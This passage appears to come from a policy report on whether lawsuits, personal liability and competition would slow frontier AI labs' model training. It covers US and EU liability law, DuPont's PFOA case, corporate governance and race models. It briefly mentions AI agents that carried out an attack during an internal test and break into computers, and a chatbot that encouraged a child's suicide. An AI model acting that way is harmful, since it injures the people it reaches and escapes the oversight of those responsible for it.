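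Holding models back may also increase this kind of risk. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that labs may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, with less and less human oversight. If half of the risk in the example arose before release, liability would bear directly on training, because a strictly liable lab would expect to pay $1.5 billion for each generation it trained, even if it released none of them.

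Whether a lab has to pay for such harm depends on the rule. Product liability generally applies only when a company sells or distributes a product. Ramakrishnan points out that it therefore misses harm from models that a lab uses internally or that thieves steal. Sacks relied on product liability and cited the July attack, but that rule would probably not cover the attack, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own test. Negligence law doesn't require a sale or distribution. The Florida Supreme Court, for instance, held in 2008 that a laboratory storing anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft.

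| Rule | Harm after release | Harm in training or internal use | How a lab can reduce its exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liable if careless | Liable if careless | Take more care |
| Product liability | Liable if the product was defective | Usually not liable | Fix the product or hold it back |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Liable | Liable | Make the activity safer or do less of it |

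### What a victim has to prove

The example assumes that the lab pays for every accident, but real victims first have to win their cases, and how often they win affects the lab's pace as well as its costs. If they won only 30 percent of the time, strict liability would cost the lab $0.9 billion for each generation. Even the fourth generation adds more than that to the lab's profit, so the lab would train all four, just as it would under negligence.

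In a negligence case, the victim must first show that the lab owed them a duty of care. This is usually easy for physical injury or property damage, but American law recognises a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. He says the customer may have no claim against anyone under existing negligence law.

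The same limit could greatly reduce what a lab would owe after a large cyberattack. If a botnet shut down a payment network for a week, the network's owner might recover the cost of damaged equipment, but shops usually could not recover their lost sales. Much of the damage from Amodei's botnet would probably be lost business like this, so a disaster that cost society $300 billion might produce valid claims for only a fraction of that.

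The victim must then prove a breach, which means the lab did something a reasonable lab would not have done, or, in a product case, a defect. Breach is hard to prove while nobody agrees on what a reasonable lab does. Weil thinks a lab that carried out all the usual tests and safety training would probably win, even if its engineers knew that users could get around the safeguards. But following common practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat lacked a working radio. Many other tugboats lacked one too, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

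A judge or jury can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. The law professor Anat Lior said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that a court may not need to see a self-driving car's software if the car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan would extend this approach to any AI model that clearly malfunctions. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the jury could find its developer negligent without further evidence of what went wrong inside the company.

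Causation is often the hardest part to prove. If criminals use AI to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if she does, the developer may blame the company that adapted the model, or the criminals who used it. Courts often excuse a defendant when someone else's crime was unforeseeable. That excuse is weaker for labs that have publicly warned about the same crime, but some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse.

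In a negligence case, the victim must also prove that the particular thing the lab did wrong caused the harm. Suppose a lab skipped a month of testing and its model later gave someone dangerous advice. The victim would have to show that the missing tests would have led the lab to fix the problem or hold the model back. Weil doubts that many victims could do this when even the developers do not understand how their models work. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when the defendant was clearly careless and the carelessness made that kind of harm more likely. Judges did something similar for workers who could not prove which company's asbestos had made them ill.

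The need to prove causation can even reward dangerous choices. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can record how people use it. If the lab instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can run a copy without leaving a record, and victims of an attack will find it harder to show which model the attacker used. A jury in a negligence case might hold the decision to publish against the lab, but under strict liability that decision would not matter.

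Finally, the victim must have suffered damage that the law compensates. Nobody can sue for election interference or a general loss of trust in the news, or sue a lab for making its rivals hurry. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives an example in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it, and OpenAI rushes to stay ahead and releases something harmful. The victims might sue OpenAI, but they could not plausibly sue Meta. So even strict liability would not make a lab pay for harm it causes by speeding up its rivals, which is one of the main dangers of moving fast.

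Strict liability would remove only the need to prove carelessness. Victims would still have to identify the right model, link it to their injury and show a loss that the law recognises.

### The law in December 2026

Negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. Each state has its own version of negligence law, so similar victims may get different results in different states.

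Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot was one. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court had reviewed the ruling. A Missouri appeals court has said that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product, but a California state court reached the opposite conclusion about social media platforms. Victims who persuade a court that software is a product may also gain less than they hope. Despite product liability's reputation for strictness, one of its main tests for a bad design weighs the design's risks against its benefits, much as a negligence case would.

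A court could impose full strict liability if it decided that developing frontier AI was abnormally dangerous. Under the most recent version of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training frontier models is uncommon, though using AI no longer is. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon.

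The main dispute would be over the second condition, because labs would deny that their work is so dangerous. Courts have been reluctant to add to the list of dangerous activities, and they seldom apply the rule to products that a manufacturer has already sold. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers if they see AI as socially useful.

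California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. It does not make them strictly liable, and victims must still prove the rest of their case. Another California law requires frontier labs to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar one. Courts often treat the violation of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, so these laws may help victims prove a breach. The laws also give labs a reason to follow their safety plans, however fast they train.

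Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would let people sue AI developers under federal law, based on product liability principles. It would settle much of the argument about whether AI is a product, but a law built on those principles may do little about models that labs never distribute. In August 2026 it was still a proposal, and Axios described a law on intimate images as the main federal AI law so far. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

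The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that companies put on the market from 9 December. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. They still have to prove a defect, but a court can presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive strengthens the threat to labs that release unsafe products in Europe. It adds less to the threat of ruinous claims after a disaster, because businesses cannot claim under it and it does not cover property used only for work. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive would not normally cover a model still in training. The European Commission proposed a second directive specifically on AI liability but abandoned it early in 2025.

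### A model bill for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has drafted a bill that comes much closer to the strict rule in the example. The bill, described in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make a frontier developer strictly liable whenever its model caused a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm could come from a single event or build up over 12 months.

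The bill covers only general-purpose models that can cause such harm and whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Universities, users and companies that only build on someone else's model are exempt, and a lab could not use a contract to pass the cost on to them. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. A lab that published a model's weights would remain responsible for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified copies. Victims could sue individually or as a group, and state attorneys general could seek penalties.

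For the lab in the example, such a law would restore most of the $3 billion cost of each generation, because a $300 billion accident is far above the threshold and victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill also appears to cover harm from models that a lab uses internally, because it applies to companies that train or control a model, whether or not they sell it.

The bill would do less about smaller accidents. A break-in that did $50 million of damage would remain under ordinary law unless enough similar ones occurred within a year. Victims would still have to show which model had caused the harm, and a lab could still owe more than it was worth. The institute promotes the bill as a way to get labs to make models safe before release, and doesn't claim that it would slow training.

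### The dispute over tort law

Tort law lets people sue those who injure them. In a 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues thought it could help govern AI by filling the gap until governments regulated frontier labs, and by backing up the regulators afterwards. It can adapt case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But it works slowly, claims can be hard to prove, and a company can pay only what it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one.

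Weil replied that liability should be the centre of AI policy. He sees the basic problem as labs creating risks that other people bear. Regulators know less than the labs about how to reduce those risks, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. If a lab had to pay for every accident, it would have a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas a negligence rule may require only the established ones. Courts would also not have to decide what counts as reasonable care. Weil accepts that labs would sometimes have to slow down, and thinks this would often be desirable.

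But he does not claim that existing law would have this effect. He wants legislators to establish strict liability in advance, so that labs know what to expect before the first disaster. He would also add compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses. He accepts that governments may need other measures to restrain a race between labs. People who oppose new AI laws can cite his reasoning about incentives, but those incentives depend on new legislation.

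Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it could restrain labs too much. A lab pays for all the harm it does but receives only part of the benefit, because some goes to people who never pay for its models. Suppose the third generation in the example helped researchers find medicines worth $2 billion to the public. Training the model would be worthwhile for society, which would gain $4 billion in profit and medicines and lose $3 billion in expected harm. A strictly liable lab would refuse to train it, because it would make $2 billion and expect to pay $3 billion in damages. Weil would keep the liability and subsidise the medical research. The government would then have to identify such benefits in order to pay for them, and nobody knows in advance what a general-purpose model will be good for.

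Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that the United States urgently needs regulation. One reason he gives is that fear of lawsuits discourages labs from investigating risks that only they can discover.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that tort law has too many shortcomings to govern the transition to advanced AI, and that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that governments authorise private organisations to certify labs that meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. In return, a certified lab would be protected from tort claims when customers misused its models. California's SB 813 grew out of a similar idea. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have protected certified developers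 in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Even without special protection, a lab could show its certificate to a jury as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

Under Ball's plan, a lab would have a strong reason to be careful, because it could otherwise lose its certificate. But once certified, it would pay nothing for misuse that its precautions failed to prevent. If all the accidents in the example came from misuse, the lab would go back to training four generations a year. A certifier could insist on a slower schedule, since Ball would let it examine a lab's internal models and research practices as well as its products. But labs could choose between competing certifiers, and one that limited the pace of training might attract few customers.

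## How a legal threat reaches the people who set the pace

When a lab loses a lawsuit, the company pays the damages. The chief executive, the directors and, at some labs, founders who control the votes decide how fast it trains its models. A claim that ruined the company might cost some of them very little, or might come after they had left.

### How DuPont's executives weighed a lawsuit

A company's lawyers are usually the first to see a legal threat. They estimate what it might cost and warn the chief executive, who decides with the board how to respond. Executives at the chemical company DuPont went ahead despite such a warning.

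DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon. In 1984 it learned that the chemical had entered the drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. Insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". Executives met to choose between giving up the chemical, incinerating the emissions, and carrying on as before. They chose to carry on, and DuPont doubled production.

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents to work out whether this made financial sense. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total, valued as of 1984. The pollution did at least $369 million of harm, by a deliberately low estimate that counted only six diseases among 70,000 people living nearby, so society would have gained from the incinerator.

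DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and medical costs, but nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. A payment due in 30 years is a smaller burden than the same payment today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. At the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 percent, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth only about $31 million when the executives met. All the payments together were worth about $100 million. If the incinerator would have prevented the claims, it was a good investment only if the executives thought the chance of having to pay was more than:

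$18.8 million ÷ $100 million ≈ 19 percent

Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives put the odds so high, because the victims needed a lot of luck. Through a family connection, the victims found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's lawyer had written candid emails when few people realised that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let healthy people sue for the cost of medical monitoring. The victims' lawyers used settlement money to fund a study of 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to the six diseases. If each of these events had an even chance, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time.

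That calculation makes DuPont look safer than it was, since the victims might have won in some other way. The 19 percent figure also depends on the high interest rates of 1984. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the same payments would have been worth about $390 million, although the incinerator's running costs would have counted for more too. Nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind. But the documents do show that they expected a very large claim and still refused a precaution costing less than 2 percent of the profit they could expect from the chemical. Slower training would cost a lab a far larger share of its expected profit.

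The delay should be shorter for a lab whose model causes a cyberattack, because the victims would know within days that something had happened, whereas DuPont's neighbours drank the water for years without knowing. But litigation can take a decade. If a lab's owners could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, $300 billion in damages due in ten years would cost them only about $116 billion in today's money. In the earlier example of a $300 billion disaster, slowing down saved the lab $3 billion, so it would accept a slowdown that cost $2 billion. A ten-year delay would cut the saving to about $1.2 billion, so the lab would refuse the same slowdown.

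Courts could correct for this by adding interest to the damages at the rate the company earns on its money, and Shapira and Zingales recommend changing the rules on interest. Investors would also mark down a lab's shares as soon as the claims looked likely to succeed, so executives who owned shares would lose money long before the lab paid any damages.

DuPont's executives responded to the legal threat by creating less evidence. An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. In 1991, when scientists asked for money to study its effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An AI lab that wanted to hide near misses could also avoid records and studies without slowing its training.

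### What executives and founders have at stake

By the time the press took up the PFOA story, DuPont's executives from the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention. In 1984 they held about 1.5 million options to buy DuPont shares at an average price of $40.85. An option gains value as the share price rises above the price fixed in the option, and is worth nothing if the share price is below it. An executive with options at $40.85 would therefore lose no more on them if the shares fell to zero than if they fell to $40.

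Executives who own shares outright do lose more as the price falls, but only until it reaches zero. For the $1 trillion lab, slowing down costs $30 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a ruinous disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. A founder who owns 1 percent of the lab, worth $10 billion, would bear $300 million of that yearly cost. The lower risk would save her only $100 million a year, even if the lab were certain to be held liable. A hired executive with $50 million in shares would give up $1.5 million a year to save $0.5 million. Both have the same financial reason as the company not to slow down.

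An investor with shares in hundreds of companies can easily absorb the failure of one, but a founder whose whole fortune is in one lab might give up some growth to protect what she already has. This is a good reason to expect founders to be more cautious than the arithmetic suggests, at least until they have sold enough shares to stay rich whatever happens.

But managers who want to protect themselves do not necessarily slow down. *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) studied companies that could expect lawsuits because their workers had handled substances that scientists newly identified as causes of cancer. These companies tended to respond by buying large businesses in unrelated industries that brought in plenty of cash, especially if their own finances were weak.

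A company that grows by buying a second business is more likely to survive a wave of lawsuits, so its managers are more likely to keep their jobs. Its other shareholders gain much less, because they could have bought shares in the second business themselves. They may lose money, since the purchase gives victims more assets to claim. Share prices fell when companies announced these purchases. Gormley and Matsa also found that the purchases depended on how many shares managers owned and how much power outside investors had, and concluded that managers were mainly protecting themselves.

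A lab could likewise respond to the threat of ruin by growing, perhaps by releasing more powerful models to bring in cash or by merging with a richer company. Founder control would make this easier, because outside shareholders could not vote the founders out. But the workers in the study had already handled the substances, and their employers could not undo that, whereas a lab can still reduce its liability for models it has not yet trained. The study is therefore a better guide to what a lab might do after a disaster, when it already expects claims.

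### Insurance, indemnities and the duty to monitor

Directors usually risk little of their own money. Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions. A 2022 change to Delaware law lets companies give senior officers some of the same protection. The charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

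Companies also promise to indemnify their directors, which means paying the directors' legal costs and often what they owe. Most large listed companies buy insurance for their directors and officers too, but it typically excludes dishonesty and deliberate wrongdoing.

People injured by a company can sue an executive for the executive's own wrongdoing, but directors are not liable just for sitting on the board. Directors are more likely to face a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues them on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. In 2013, for example, a shareholder brought such a suit against Elon Musk and other Tesla leaders after battery fires in the Model S sent the share price down. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2018) reports that insurance covers all or part of the settlement in most of these cases. It cites as an exception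 Larry Ellison, then chief executive of Oracle, who agreed in 2005 to give $100 million to charity and pay $22 million in legal fees, though these sums were small relative to his multibillion-dollar fortune.

One kind of derivative suit can make directors personally liable for failing to monitor whether their company obeys the law. It comes from a line of Delaware decisions that began with the *Caremark* case in 1996. Shareholders must prove bad faith by showing that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board or knowingly ignored the warnings that system produced. The judge in *Caremark* thought this was possibly the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

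Some of these suits do get past the first stage. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

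These decisions give a lab's directors a reason to set up a safety committee and read its reports, but much less reason to slow down. Delaware courts have refused to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks, as when Citigroup's shareholders sued over its losses on subprime mortgages. If a lab's directors heard regularly that its models were dangerous and chose to keep training at full speed without breaking any law, they would probably be safe from a *Caremark* claim.

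Shapira and Zingales want courts to strengthen the duty, because it brings bad news from the bottom of a company to the top. That could help victims too, since a warning that reached the board would be useful evidence in a negligence case against the company.

If a disaster bankrupted the lab, someone acting for its creditors, including the victims, could pursue the company's claims against its directors. But the charter would still shield the directors from liability for mere carelessness, and the insurance would be tiny compared with the harm.

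### Whether a board may choose to slow down

Delaware law does not require a board to train models as fast as possible. Judges leave business decisions to directors who are properly informed, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest. A board that slowed down to avoid lawsuits or keep its customers' trust would almost certainly be legally safe, even if it turned out to be too cautious.

Directors of an ordinary company are in a weaker legal position if they admit that they are sacrificing shareholders' interests to benefit everyone else. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled that the two men who controlled Craigslist could not use a for-profit company to pursue a community mission while rejecting the aim of increasing its value to shareholders. The threat of ruinous liability helps a cautious board because protecting strangers then also protects the company's own money.

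Anthropic's directors have more freedom because it is a public-benefit corporation, so they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public purpose. They could slow down solely because faster training endangered other people. NDTV Profit points out that Anthropic can also turn down deals on safety grounds even when accepting them would make shareholders more money.

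But this status adds little to the legal threat. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike the balance, so accident victims and the general public cannot. OpenAI is also a public-benefit corporation, but its directors are under a stricter rule. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general got the company to agree that its directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

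Control of the votes may matter more than a company's legal form. Anthropic's co-founders were set to keep most of the voting power after the share sale, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Founders with this much power can slow down without worrying that impatient shareholders will replace them. They can also speed up when other shareholders fear a lawsuit, because those shareholders can complain or sell but cannot outvote the founders.

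Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they can choose directors who would put safety ahead of profit. The directors can replace the chief executive, which gives the trust real power over the pace of training. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that is still true, the co-founders' votes as shareholders would count heavily.

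Anthropic's trust makes a voluntary slowdown more likely, but it also makes liability less important to the decision. The trustees would lose no money if a lawsuit made the company's shares worthless, so only the danger itself or the company's mission could persuade them to slow down. Sacks predicted that the labs would slow down for selfish reasons, but the trust gives part of the decision to people who don't have those reasons.

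Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a lab is acting from fear of lawsuits or concern for the public. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and told investors that this might cost it revenue. Either motive would explain that decision, which restricted a product but did not slow training.

### Threats aimed at managers themselves

Managers may respond more strongly to lawsuits that name them personally. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 American states made it harder to bring derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Shareholders in those states must first ask the board to act, and boards almost never agree to pursue a case against their own members. In other states, shareholders can skip this step if they show that asking would be pointless.

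Lin and colleagues compared companies incorporated in the 23 states with companies headquartered in the same places but incorporated elsewhere. They used about 57,000 yearly records from 4,526 public companies between 1976 and 2006. After the laws took effect, derivative suits fell by about a fifth, and the affected companies raised their research spending by about an eighth of the average. These companies did not produce significantly more patents overall, but they did produce about 10 to 12 percent more patents that drew mainly on knowledge new to the company.

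The increase in research spending came from industries with volatile share prices, where lawsuits are more common. In those industries, the increase was more than a quarter of the average. Lin and colleagues found no clear effect in industries with steadier share prices. The published version of *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2021), which uses a matched sample of companies, reports the same overall pattern.

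These results give some support to Sacks and Kessler. If companies do more research when lawsuits become harder to bring, they may do less when lawsuits become easier, and AI labs work in a volatile industry. Ni and Yin (2016), in *Shareholder Litigation Rights and the Cost of Debt*, found that the same laws also made borrowing more expensive, partly because managers took more risks.

But the lawsuits in the study came from shareholders who had lost money, often after the share price had fallen. An executive who fears such a suit has reason to avoid unproven ideas, but less reason to stop making models larger by methods that already work. If he slowed down and competitors took his customers, the share price might fall and bring on the lawsuit he feared. A founder with most of the votes also has less to fear from a suit that damages his reputation, because nobody can easily dismiss him.

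A study of nineteenth-century bankers comes closer to testing what happens when managers must pay for losses themselves. In the 1860s and 1870s, shareholders in a failed American national bank could lose their investment and also have to pay the bank's creditors up to the face value of their shares. If a banker was married, creditors could often take his wife's property too. New England states passed laws protecting a wife's property, but only in new marriages, so two bankers in the same state could face very different losses depending on when they married.

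A VoxEU article about the research describes a banker and his wife who each have $100. He invests $75 of his money in his bank. If the bank fails, depositors can claim another $75 from the couple if they married before the law changed, but only the $25 he has left if they married afterwards.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks run by the protected men borrowed more relative to their capital. These banks also made more risky and fraudulent loans, were slower to admit losses, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Men who married later may also have been younger and bolder, but the effects were largest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

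This is good evidence that people run a company more cautiously when they would personally lose money if it failed. The evidence on borrowing is especially relevant to pace, because a bank that borrows more takes on more business with the same capital, as well as choosing riskier business. But a failed bank owed a definite sum to its depositors, who did not have to prove that the banker had been careless. Victims of an AI accident would have to win a much harder case before an executive lost anything.

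### Personal and criminal liability

Applying the bankers' rule to AI could mean making executives and controlling shareholders pay some of the damages that a lab could not. In the running example, the hired executive needed another $1 million a year of expected savings before slowing down was worth it to her. Since slowing cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, she would need to have another $100 million at risk. That is twice the value of her shares, but some executives have that much money elsewhere.

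The founder would have to face losing another $20 billion. If her fortune was in the lab's shares, the disaster would already have destroyed it, leaving little to take. Personal liability therefore has the same limit as company liability, and it reaches that limit soonest for the founders with the most control. The rule would also have to stop the lab or an insurer from paying on the executive's behalf.

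A milder version would hold back part of executives' pay for several years and cancel it after a serious accident. British regulators introduced similar rules for senior bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. Nobody would have to recover money that an executive had already spent or hidden. Executives would also remain exposed after they left, unlike DuPont's. But losing the held-back pay would matter little to a founder who already had billions.

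The threat of prison does not depend on how much a defendant owns, and neither an employer nor an insurer can serve the sentence. In an article for Common Dreams, Les Leopold proposes prosecuting executives under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, when their AI systems break into other people's computers. Sentences range from one to 20 years. He expects that labs would quickly introduce effective controls if "pacing the frontier" meant staying out of jail. But labs might satisfy prosecutors by improving their controls without slowing training.

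Proof is a serious obstacle. The offence Leopold has in mind requires someone to knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. An executive who did not know that the company's agents would attack anyone has a strong defence, and nobody can prosecute the software. Prosecutors would also have to persuade a jury of a person's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even though dozens of people may have made the decisions that led to the attack. Leopold wants prosecutors to test the existing law, and Congress to amend it where it falls short.

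American law sometimes punishes executives without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, but not that he intended it. His fine was $250. A long prison sentence is much harder to justify on the same basis, particularly if the executive took every precaution then known, or if a customer had altered the model. A law that allowed such sentences might also drive the most cautious people out of the top jobs.

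Another Common Dreams article answers the complaint about fairness by comparing reckless AI executives to drunk drivers. Drivers know that alcohol makes a crash more likely, so the law can punish them before they hurt anyone. Similarly, the heads of AI labs have publicly warned that their technology is dangerous. If taking the risk were itself the offence, prosecutors would not have to wait for a disaster or prove what caused it, and it would not matter whether the lab could pay.

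But drivers also know how much alcohol the law allows. The law sets no equivalent limit for training an AI model, so legislators would have to create one, perhaps by making it a crime to train models above a certain level of capability without specified safeguards. That might well slow the labs down, but it would be a form of the regulation that Sacks and Kessler consider unnecessary.

A law against hiding danger would be easier to justify. But if executives can be punished only for what they knew, they have a reason to avoid finding out, as DuPont's did when they put off the study. Punishing them regardless of what they knew will send some to prison for accidents they could not have foreseen. Legislators could avoid part of this dilemma by requiring labs to carry out particular tests and making it a crime to skip them or to falsify or conceal the results. Prosecutors would then need to prove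 only that someone had done one of these things.

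## What competition does to the incentive

Executives who would lose everything in a disaster might still refuse to slow down if doing so would let a rival take the lead. Slowing down makes a ruinous lawsuit less likely, but it also makes the lab less likely to win whatever the labs are competing for, and that may be the bigger loss.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of ability, then chooses its safety precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose precautions of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which is worth nothing to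 anyone. Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which is measured as "enmity". At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

If enmity is at its maximum, nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, and the largest possible gap in ability between teams affects who wins as much as the gap between full precautions and none, then two teams would each choose precautions of 0.5. The chance of disaster would be 50 percent. With five teams it would be 80 percent. A team's recklessness hurts it only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams, but cutting precautions improves its chances as much as before. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how this can spiral, as each company that cuts its precautions puts the others behind and gives them a reason to cut theirs, until winning is barely worth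 the risk.

This race is more dangerous when each team knows its own ability, or every team's. The chance of disaster then rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five, because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to take risks. Adding teams can make the race safer, though, when ability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race.

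The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out lawsuits, but adding them is easy. Suppose a team whose AI causes a disaster must pay damages equal to the value of the prize, and can afford to pay them. In the first example, where nobody knows anyone's ability, the two teams would choose complete safety. With five teams, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 percent to 30 percent. Liability can therefore counteract a race if the damages are large compared with the prize.

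### Two labs and a lawsuit

A simpler race shows how large the damages might have to be. Two labs compete for a $600 billion prize, and each can train its models fast or slowly. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning and expects $300 billion. If only one goes fast, it wins 80 percent of the time and expects $480 billion, while the slow lab expects $120 billion. Going fast therefore raises a lab's expected winnings by $180 billion whatever its rival does, from $300 billion to $480 billion if the rival is slow and from $120 billion to $300 billion if the rival is fast.

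Going fast also raises a lab's chance of causing a harm that it must pay for, from 4 percent to 10 percent. Those 6 percentage points outweigh the gain only if the harm would cost the lab more than:

$180 billion ÷ 0.06 = $3,000 billion

Suppose the harm would cost a lab $1,000 billion. The table shows what the lab can expect to make, in billions of dollars, after subtracting expected damages.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
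|---|---|---|
| Lab goes slowly | 260 | 80 |
| Lab goes fast | 380 | 200 |

In either column, a lab does better by going fast, so both labs go fast and each expects $200 billion. If both had gone slowly, each would have expected $260 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Elon Musk, who seems to have reasoned similarly about his own companies. Musk said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised they were coming with or without him, and decided he would rather take part than watch.

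The threshold depends heavily on how much speed improves a lab's chance of winning. If a lone fast lab won only 60 percent of the time, speed would gain it $60 billion and the threshold would fall to $1,000 billion. Nobody knows the true chance. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses numbers that give a lab with a one-year head start odds of about 2.5 to 1 against a single rival. Those odds amount to a 71 percent chance of winning, which would put the threshold at about $2,100 billion.

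A lab cannot lose more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit can slow it only if it is worth more than the threshold. At the offer price, Anthropic is worth $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which is above the lower threshold of $1 trillion but at most half of the higher one, $3 trillion. Both thresholds assume that victims always collect. If they collected only 30 percent of the time, the thresholds would rise to $3.3 trillion and $10 trillion, and Anthropic would be worth less than half of either.

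### A rule that binds every rival

The example also shows the strongest case for liability. If the harm would cost each lab more than the threshold, each does better by going slowly whatever the other does. Both then slow down, stay level and keep an even chance of the prize. Neither has to trust, inspect or negotiate with the other. A lab that would never slow down alone could do so because it knows its rival faces the same courts.

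This route also avoids the antitrust problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not stop them from separately making the same decision. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit claiming a conspiracy must allege more than parallel behaviour. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a joint slowdown, by contrast, could look like an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent even a pause the labs could verify.

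That protection is weaker for executives who have publicly urged each other to slow down, because a plaintiff could cite those statements as evidence of an agreement. People who win private antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so the fear of lawsuits can also discourage labs from slowing down together.

Gan's model gives some idea of what a common liability rule might achieve. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. When the labs race, they spend half their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that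 maximised their joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

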